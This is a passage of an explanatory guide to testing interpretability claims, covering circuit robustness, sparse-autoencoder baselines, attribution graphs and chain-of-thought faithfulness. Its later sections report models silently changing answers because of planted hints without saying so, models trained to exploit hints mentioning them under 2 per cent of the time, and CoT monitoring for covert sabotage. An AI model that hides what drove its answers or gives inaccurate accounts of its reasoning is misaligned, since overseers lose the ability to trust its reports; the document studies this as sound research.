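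Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the output stays the same when the experimenter swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the heads carry only the number, swapping their activations between a cheerful message and a curt one should make no difference, provided that both propose 112. If the tutor's acceptance of wrong answers falls from 80 to 50 after such swaps, the heads must have been carrying something else as well, perhaps the pupil's tone.

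### New prompts and new data

An explanation can fit the prompts that produced it and no others. The experimenter should therefore keep some prompts aside, and should also reword them. Barez and colleagues measure consistency across rewordings with

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects / average of the squared effects)

If ablating the heads lowers the score by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on three wordings of a question, consistency is 0.98. If it lowers the score by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, consistency is 0.56, and the explanation probably depends on one wording.

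Labels for single neurons and features also need testing. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers think one neuron detects lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. A clinician who trusted the label could choose the wrong treatment.

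Researchers usually label a neuron by testing a list of concepts and picking the one that best matches when the neuron is active. Yan and colleagues work out how far chance can distort that choice. When the match is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ every measured match lies within

√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where C is the number of candidate concepts and n the number of images. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.023, so the chosen label is at most 0.046 worse than the best one on the list.

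A small margin does not help if the measure itself is poor. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated cases, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 per cent. The two agree on 95 per cent of images, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, yet the concept appears in only 1.8 per cent of the images that activate the neuron. Reporting only the 95 per cent agreement would make a nearly worthless label look excellent.

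To test whether a neuron's label is stable, Yan and colleagues randomly resample the original images, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again. They do this 100 times and report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs. A neuron that needs six labels to reach 95 has no settled meaning. They tried the method only on vision models, and it can't detect errors caused by the original set of images. If every image of lung opacity comes from the same hospital, the method will choose the wrong label in every run, and only images from another hospital could reveal the error.

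### Comparison with random parts

An explanation's score means little unless we know what score a meaningless explanation would get. Barez and colleagues advise comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of the same number of components. If eight random heads had a necessity of 0.6, the tutor's 0.7 would be unimpressive.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, which learn a direction for each feature and a rule for when it is active. If high scores on the standard tests showed that an autoencoder had found the model's real features, an autoencoder with random directions or random rules should score much lower.

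The researchers built three such baselines. The first uses random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the model's real activations, and keeps them fixed during training. The second starts from random directions and lets each one turn at most about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). The third uses random rules for when features respond, and learns only the threshold and the directions.

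The abstract compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on three tests of whether features are meaningful:

- Interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90. One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 further texts do so. The score is the share of correct guesses.
- Probing, 0.69 against 0.72. The researchers pick the single feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.50.
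- Causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72. They transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table gives averages over three training runs for one autoencoder design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

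| | Fully trained | Fixed random directions | Directions kept near random | Random activation rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, with 1 for a perfect copy. The fixed random directions come close to the trained autoencoder on probing but are clearly worse at causal editing. Only the near-random directions match it at causal editing, and training can still tilt these some way towards a real feature. A direction at the 0.8 limit can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of closely matching any given feature, but their calculation does not rule out a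 partial match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, causal editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637, so the freedom to tilt accounts for at most a small part of the scores.

Training does make some difference. Across 30 comparisons covering several layers and models, the trained autoencoders rebuilt activations significantly better than the baselines every time, and did significantly better on probing in 21 cases and on causal editing in 20. The baselines still give reason to doubt that a high-scoring feature is real, because among tens of thousands of random directions, one will correlate with almost any concept.

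Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. Each autoencoder was set to learn 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three recovered just 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

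The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK lost its advantage over its baselines on a real language model. The experiment therefore shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still learn wrong features, but it doesn't show what share of the features in any real autoencoder are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a widely used suite of such tests by other means, including scoring the same autoencoder repeatedly, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

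### Other defensible settings

Looking for a circuit requires choosing an ablation method, a metric, a cut-off for size and many other things. Competent people can choose differently, and the explanation should hold whichever choices they make. Mahale measured how often it holds for GPT-2, on the same name task that Chen and colleagues used.

Mahale's motive was legal, since the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how those systems work, and a circuit might seem to supply it. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published software: the search objective, the ablation method, the altered inputs, the metric, the cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the cut-off. Each of the remaining 7,561 produced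 a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement gave the layers where most of the circuit lies and whether it is small, moderate or widely distributed.

The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two combinations drawn at random lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over the statements. If five of ten analysts place the behaviour in early layers, four in late layers and one in the middle, the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 12 + 0)/90 = 0.64.

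Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the combinations, described a widely distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5 per cent, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Agreeing on a single metric would lower the flip rate to 59.4 per cent, but agreeing on any one of the other choices would leave it above 70 per cent.

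Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Different settings select between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit's size affects both parts of the statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for random sets of connections. Random sets seemed more stable across all sizes, at 67.7 per cent, only because a large random set touches every component in the model and always yields the same statement. The discovered circuits therefore carry information, but more than a quarter of equal-sized pairs still conflict.

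The 73.2 per cent also includes circuits that a sufficiency test would reject. About a third of the usable combinations produced circuits of only ten connections, which were right on about 51 per cent of examples, hardly better than guessing between two names. Discarding circuits that cannot do the task would change the flip rate, but even among circuits with 1,000 connections, 51 per cent of pairs gave different statements. One of the four metrics also accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of the planned 25, because almost every combination that used it produced a circuit.

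Mahale also checked whether the circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. If so, they should tend to get the same examples right. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two circuits that are each right on 80 per cent of examples would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and agreement at exactly that rate gives a kappa of 0. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits shared mistakes hardly more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because circuits near 50 per cent accuracy are mostly guessing, and the best circuits, at 95 per cent, make few mistakes to compare.

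The study covers one small model and one task, and its flip rate depends on the program that turns circuits into statements. When Mahale moved the boundaries between the size labels "small", "moderate" and "distributed", the flip rate ranged from 70 to 77 per cent. It was 57 per cent when the statements left out size. A replication on a second model was planned but had not begun when the paper appeared.

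### Attribution graphs

Researchers have also had successes, most visibly with attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. The method traces how the model arrives at its output on a single prompt, rather than looking for one circuit behind a whole task.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. They then run a prompt and draw a graph whose points are the active features. The strength of the link between two features is

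link = strength of the source feature × sum of its effects on the target, per unit of strength

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of that strength raises a "capital city" feature by 0.5 through one layer and 0.25 through another, the link between them is 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. A person groups and prunes the features until the graph is readable.

This explains behaviour in terms of concepts, whereas the circuits above consist of whole attention heads and MLPs. Anthropic (2025) released tools for drawing such graphs for models with public weights, so outsiders can check published accounts and produce their own.

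Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and noted that the examples they published were successes. The estimate reflects their own judgement, so it measures how often the graphs gave useful leads, not how often their explanations were confirmed. A more objective measure would compare how well people predict the model's behaviour on new prompts with and without the graph. If they are right 70 per cent of the time with it and 55 per cent without, the graph improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points, though it could still misdescribe the model.

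A graph describes the replacement model, so it needs to be validated on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues developed validation tools along with the method. As with any circuit, the basic check is to weaken the "Texas" feature's direction in the original model and see whether "capital city" weakens and the answer changes as the graph predicts. Even if the graph passes this check, it may be missing part of the mechanism, because the transcoder only approximates the MLPs. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

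Wu and Barez (2026) also explain single prompts, but work on the model's own connections. Their method descends from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping a connection's activation by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the output. For example, if the activation goes from 3 to 1 and the output changes by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. This is fast because two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every connection. But the slope may change between 3 and 1, so the real effect might be only 0.4. Wu and Barez extend a later version, which improves the estimate by averaging slopes taken at several points between the two activations. The result is still an estimate, so the experimenter should carry out the most important swaps and compare.

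### How closely a replacement follows the model

An explanation built on a replacement assumes that the replacement preserves what the model uses. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offers a way to certify this for sparse autoencoders. The method overwrites the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, lets the rest of the model run, and measures the model's loss in predicting text, in bits (lower is better). Picking tokens at random from the vocabulary of Meta's Llama-3-8B would give a loss of 16.97 bits.

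The certificate is an upper limit on the original model's loss, worked out by way of the reconstruction:

limit = loss with the reconstruction + change in loss that the reconstruction causes + Δ × share of new texts that need unlisted features

Here Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama. The listed features are those that appeared in an earlier sample of text. A further term allows for chance and shrinks as the researchers test more text. The autoencoder passes if the limit is below the score for random picking.

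At layer 30 of Llama, the limit without the term for chance is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029 = 7.2 bits, which clearly passes. At layer 16 it is 10.72 + 5.45 + 17 × 0.0518 = 17.05 bits, just above the value for random picking, so more testing could not make it pass. Layers 4, 8 and 12 were worse, while layers 20, 24 and 28 passed.

In one example, the prompt says that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist. The model should predict "silent" as the last word of the conclusion that Mira is not completely silent. It did so with the reconstruction at layer 24, but predicted an exclamation mark with the one at layer 12. Early reconstructions were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

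The certificate is easy to pass. Layer 20 passed even though the altered model's top prediction matched the original's only 36 per cent of the time, and at layer 30 the figure was still only 67 per cent. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the strongest features at each position. Some of the autoencoders may not have been trained with that rule, so the test could make them look worse than they are. The certificate tests only predictions, so an autoencoder can pass while every label on its features is wrong. It is most useful for ruling autoencoders out. If an account of how the tutor handles multiplication relied on a layer-12 reconstruction like Llama's, it would describe a system that can no longer do what the model does.

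### What to disclose

A reader can judge an explanation only with enough detail to see how it might have failed. For the tutor, an invented disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Eight named heads carry any wrong product in the message into the answer |
| Result that would refute it | Fewer than 40 of 50 swaps give the predicted number |
| Prompts | 100 to find the heads, 100 new ones to test them, three wordings of each |
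| Replacement values | Resampled from messages with no proposed answer; zero ablation also reported |
| Scores | Necessity 0.70, sufficiency 0.75, 41 of 50 swaps as predicted |
| Other behaviours measured | Acceptance of right answers down 10 points, polite replies down 4 |
| Random comparison | 1,000 sets of eight random heads; highest necessity 0.20 |
| Other settings | 60 combinations tried: 48 gave these heads, 6 gave others, 6 gave no circuit |
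| Rival explanation | Tendency to please; the tutor also accepted 71 of 100 wrong answers from worksheets |
| Failures | No effect on 22 of 100 prompts, mostly those with three-digit numbers |

Researchers whose explanation relies on a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder should also give a figure for how closely the altered model matches the original, and the scores of a random baseline trained in the same way. If the explanation concerns one prompt, they should say how many prompts they tried before finding one with a readable explanation.

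Mahale proposes that the filer list every defensible combination of settings, calculate the share that supports the most common claim, and accept the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement. In the tutor's case, 48 of the 54 combinations that produced a circuit agree. That share, 0.89, passes with a tolerance of 0.20 but not with 0.10. If the 6 combinations without a circuit count as disagreement, the share is 0.80. Mahale's own most common claim had a share of 0.41. Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct, but a filer can raise the share by listing fewer alternatives, so the disclosure should also name the options left out and give a reason for each.

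## How to test a model's own account of its reasoning

Testing a circuit requires access to a model's weights and often many hours of computation, but reading what the model writes about its own reasoning requires neither. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought (CoT). Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, usually in a separate text before the answer to the user.

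### Why the text is tempting

A chain of thought is written in plain language and looks like the working in a maths exam. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built a chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

The text can also be part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model reads back every token it writes. One pass through the layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, but a model that has written "7 × 6 = 42" can use the 42 on a later pass. However, the model may ignore what it wrote or rely on something it left out. The homework tutor could write out a correct multiplication and still approve 112 because the pupil proposed it.

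Anthropic's 2025 attribution-graph work includes a case in which a model's stated method differs from the one researchers traced inside it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum while separately working out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

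Both methods give 95, so checking the answer could not have exposed the mismatch. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and separately learned to add. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the same types of feature in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found neurons that track (x + y) mod 10, the last digit of the sum, so the last-digit route is not limited to one model or tracing tool.

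Claude gave its account after answering, so the account could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and might affect it, so chains of thought need separate tests.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the most common test. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues shifted models' answers although the chains of thought never mentioned them. The test now usually runs as follows:

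1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is

rate of admitted influence = switches to the hinted answer that the text acknowledges / all switches to the hinted answer

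In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions without hints and then with them. With hints, it gives the hinted answer to 40 questions. It had already given that answer to 10 of them without hints, so it switched on 30. The model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning for 18 of those 30, an acknowledgement rate of 60 per cent, and the other 12 are silent switches.

Other denominators give other numbers from the same answers:

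| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted share of switches | 18/30 | 60% |
| Admitted share of all hinted answers, if the text mentions the hint in 2 of the 10 that did not switch | 20/40 | 50% |
| Admitted share of switches, leaving out 3 that would have happened by chance | 18/27 | 67% |
| Silent switches as a share of all questions | 12/100 | 12% |

The correction for chance matters because many models generate text partly at random and may change an answer when asked again. To estimate the correction, the researcher repeats the questions without the hint and counts how many answers move to the same wrong option.

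### What the hint tests found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain of thought is faithful. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting such hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

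Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, options reordered so that the target always came first, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The main results leave out the reordered options, which changed few answers. With the other five hints, the models switched 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

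DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Any of these could have raised the score, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

A high admission rate also doesn't mean that a model makes few silent switches. DeepSeek-R1 admitted a larger share of its switches than OLMo-3-7B, which admitted 56.9 per cent. But the hints switched 1,193 of DeepSeek-R1's answers and only 580 of OLMo's, out of 2,490 hinted runs each. Silent switches therefore make up about 12 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's runs and 10 per cent of OLMo's, so OLMo does better when measured by how often a user gets a silently influenced answer.

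In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Only the thinking text contained such a word in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. Both texts contained one in 32.4 per cent of cases, neither did in 11.8 per cent, and only the answer did in 0.5 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the thinking text contained a matching word in 93 per cent of its cases, but none of its answers did.

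These figures are rough because some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", turn up in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and long thinking texts give more chances for an accidental match than short answers do. The gap is still too wide to rely on the final answer alone. Young hypothesises that training which rewards only the answer does not encourage models to repeat the acknowledgement there, although the paper's title suggests that they withhold something they know.

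### Who decides what counts as admitting

When there are thousands of texts, researchers usually use a program to judge whether each one acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 set phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4 per cent. Having three language models vote on the texts where the search found nothing raised the rate to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave a rate of 69.7 per cent.

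| Hint | Switched answers | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The professor's opinion produced the widest gap. A typical text mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. In 883 cases only the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely above chance.

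The panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, so they may not disagree much about these texts. The panel never saw the 96.8 per cent of them that the phrase search had already accepted. The gap therefore comes mainly from counting a mention as enough.

Young calls both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes, and the stricter one is better for explaining an answer. A mention shows a reviewer that the hint was there, but not that it decided the answer. A text that credits the chemistry misleads the reviewer about the real cause, since the model chose a different option before the professor was mentioned.

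The choice also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 by phrase search and panel, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Sonnet, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Sonnet's rate of 69.7 per cent gives each switched answer equal weight, so the hints that changed the most answers count most. Giving each of the five hints equal weight would lower the rate to 63.3 per cent.

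Young has no human labels to show which classifier is most accurate. The phrase search's 74.4 per cent total is also doubtful, because Young's rates for the separate hints, weighted by the number of cases, average 81.9 per cent. The other two totals match their breakdowns. Young recommends running at least two classifiers, reporting the range and publishing the judge's full instructions. Sonnet's judgements cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases, so expense is not a good reason to use only one classifier.

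### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Hint tests show what the text leaves out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the text to test whether the model uses what is in it. Suppose the tutor writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102" and answers 102.

The experimenter cuts the reasoning short by stopping it after "10 × 6 = 60" and asking for the answer. If the tutor still replies 102, it did not need the remaining steps. To corrupt the reasoning, the experimenter changes 42 to 52 and lets the tutor continue. The written number affected the answer if the tutor replies 112, while a reply of 102 means the tutor ignored or corrected the change. Rewording tests whether the exact choice of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. If it does, a paraphrase with the same meaning would remove that information and change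 the answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models and found that how much the written reasoning affected the answer varied a great deal between tasks. When they paraphrased the reasoning, they found little sign of a hidden code in its wording. The more of the paraphrased reasoning a model received, the more often it reached its original answer, as one would expect if the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

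Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked how the difficulty of a task changes this. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, planted an error in one step, cut the text there and made the model continue. Asking for the answer in a new message would have let the model start again from the question. The error carried through to a wrong answer in these shares of continuations:

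| Test | Normal accuracy | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors were wrong numbers in the maths problems and misleading sentences in the other tests, so the kind of error might have explained the difference. Jia and Mu swapped the error types. Misleading sentences carried through in 6.5 per cent of cases on the school maths problems, and wrong numbers carried through in 64.5 per cent of cases on hard arithmetic. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. The pattern also held for Llama-3.1-8B, but a small reasoning model made from DeepSeek-R1 resisted planted errors more generally.

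A model that gets only 58 per cent of questions right might also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Words from the planted error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the error contributed to some of these failures. But when two people checked a sample, they judged that the model had ignored the error in 40 per cent of one group of BIG-Bench Hard failures. The 40.9 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, although Jia and Mu say the correction does not reverse the trend.

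How often the judge labelled the model as ignoring an error, rather than noticing and fixing it, depended almost entirely on the judge's instructions. Among the continuations that did not go wrong, the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent across four versions of the instructions. The rate of carried-through errors was the same under all four.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the text gives a monitor no useful information, which is more than their experiment shows. If a model reaches the right answer despite a wrong number in its text, it did not rely on that number, but its original text could still have described the calculation correctly.

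Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time instead, which needs no access to weights, and did so for 16 models. Necessity is the share of removals that change the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer when given alone. They combine the two as

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On GSM8K, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.7 per cent, for a score of 0.86. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8 per cent and a sufficiency of 80.3 per cent, and scored 0.017. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative.

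Low necessity also has a more innocent explanation. When one sentence is removed, the others may repeat its content or let the model work it out again, much as backup heads hide the effect of ablating a main one. Kimi-K2.5 evidently needed its written steps, since it answered 96 per cent of the maths problems correctly with them and 2 per cent without, but removing any single step changed only 1.4 per cent of its answers.

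The high scores are questionable too. On a task with two possible answers, positive or negative, o4-mini had a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent, whereas guessing would have recovered the original answer about half the time. Such a low figure suggests o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the edited text, and the method counted this as a changed answer.

### Comparing the text with the activations

Editing a model's written reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning matches the computation behind its answer, since the model could follow its written steps and still be influenced by something it never wrote down. To check that, researchers have to examine the model's internals.

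Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in both runs at the point where the model gives its answer. Then they removed those features from the direct run and measured

Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer with the shared features removed

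Δp is the drop in probability, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.30 gives a Δp of 0.50. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8 per cent more likely than cases in general to show an above-median drop. In a case study, some features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

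A large Δp is weak evidence that the text is faithful. Both runs end in the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent that answer regardless of the reasoning. The method also assumes that an autoencoder's features are the model's own, which is in doubt.

Activations can also help identify suspect texts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on how activations change across layers and over the course of the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts and the share of unfaithful texts that a method identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. On five datasets from a Qwen3 model, the classifier averaged 0.749, while a language model that read only the text averaged 0.575, little better than guessing. The classifier still made too many mistakes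 to be relied on in an individual case, and it needs labelled examples to train on.

### When incomplete text is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests are too strict. They argue that a model's computation runs in parallel across many components and no step-by-step explanation could include all of it, so an explanation can omit a hint without misdescribing the reasoning. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful". It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a hint, such as a professor's opinion, changed the answer, because they can't learn that from an explanation that leaves the hint out.

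METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints usually used in these tests are so simple that a model can process them in a single pass through its layers, without needing to write about them. Dangerous behaviour such as planning covert sabotage is more complicated, so a model would probably have to work it out in writing.

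METR tested models' accounts of their reasoning by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems that they could not solve unaided. Each problem came with one of 131 clues, ranging from the plain answer to puzzles such as a sum hidden in a software comment. The answers had to be whole numbers, which made guessing impractical, so a model that solved a problem must have used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could decipher each clue without writing out its reasoning.

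In the 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to decipher without writing, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which a text meets if it contains the calculation that the clue called for, even if the model attributes the numbers to a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clue was hard.

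METR then gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue, and about 99 per cent even when the clue was trivial. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without one, so most of its alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and flag about 3,800 others, so only about 1 alarm in 40 would be real.

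METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more. The results held up against modest efforts to make the models disguise their reasoning. But what a model can do without writing out its reasoning differs between models and is likely to grow, so developers would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### Which uses survive

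METR agrees with its opponents that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But the text is still useful for monitoring behaviour that is too complicated for the model to carry out without writing down its reasoning. A developer can test whether a task is that complicated by giving it to the model with no written reasoning and seeing whether the model fails. The monitor should read the thinking text as well as the answer, and developers should not train the model against bad reasoning in that text, because doing so can teach the model to leave that reasoning out.

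The thinking text is also an easy place to find ideas about a cause. If the tutor's text includes a comment that the pupil seems confident and that a correction might discourage them, the company has a reason to test whether the tutor is trying to please the pupil, for instance with the worksheet question.

We can conclude much less from what the text leaves out. If the tutor's reasoning never mentions the pupil's 112, the company cannot assume that the number did not affect the answer. The company can find out by deleting the number from the message and asking again. Likewise, a chain of thought that leaves out a defendant's address is no evidence that the address did not affect a prediction of reoffending.

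## How steering one behaviour changes others

Suppose the company concludes that its tutor accepts wrong answers to please pupils, and steers it towards rejecting such answers by changing its activations. Other behaviours depend on the same activations, so the tutor may also change in ways the company did not intend.

### What goes into a steering direction

A steering direction v is usually the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of texts, most often recorded at the last token of each text. Researchers can sort the texts by what the prompt asks for or by what the model does. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, ran requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and averaged the differences in activations. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*,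 studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorised. They subtracted the average activations when the model followed its memory from the average when it followed the prompt.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common on average and keeps everything else. If the activations are a sum of features, then

v = Σ (average strength in group 1 − average strength in group 2) × direction of the feature

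Suppose the company's examples of holding firm have an average strength of 3 on a "disagreement" feature, against 1 for the examples of giving way. They are also terser, so they average 2 on a "short sentences" feature, against 0.5. Subtracting the averages gives a direction with 2 parts disagreement and 1.5 parts short sentences, so the steered tutor will also be terse. The company can prevent this by matching the two groups for length and tone, but it can only match them on differences that someone has thought of.

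### When two behaviours overlap

A model may represent two behaviours with overlapping directions, so even perfectly matched examples may not give a direction that isolates one of them. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosine similarities between the directions for five personality traits, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.68 for extraversion and openness, −0.55 for neuroticism and agreeableness, and only 0.04 for conscientiousness and extraversion.

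Two dimensions are enough to work out the consequences. Let the tutor's directions, both of length 1, be

firmness v = (1, 0), warmth w = (−0.6, 0.8)

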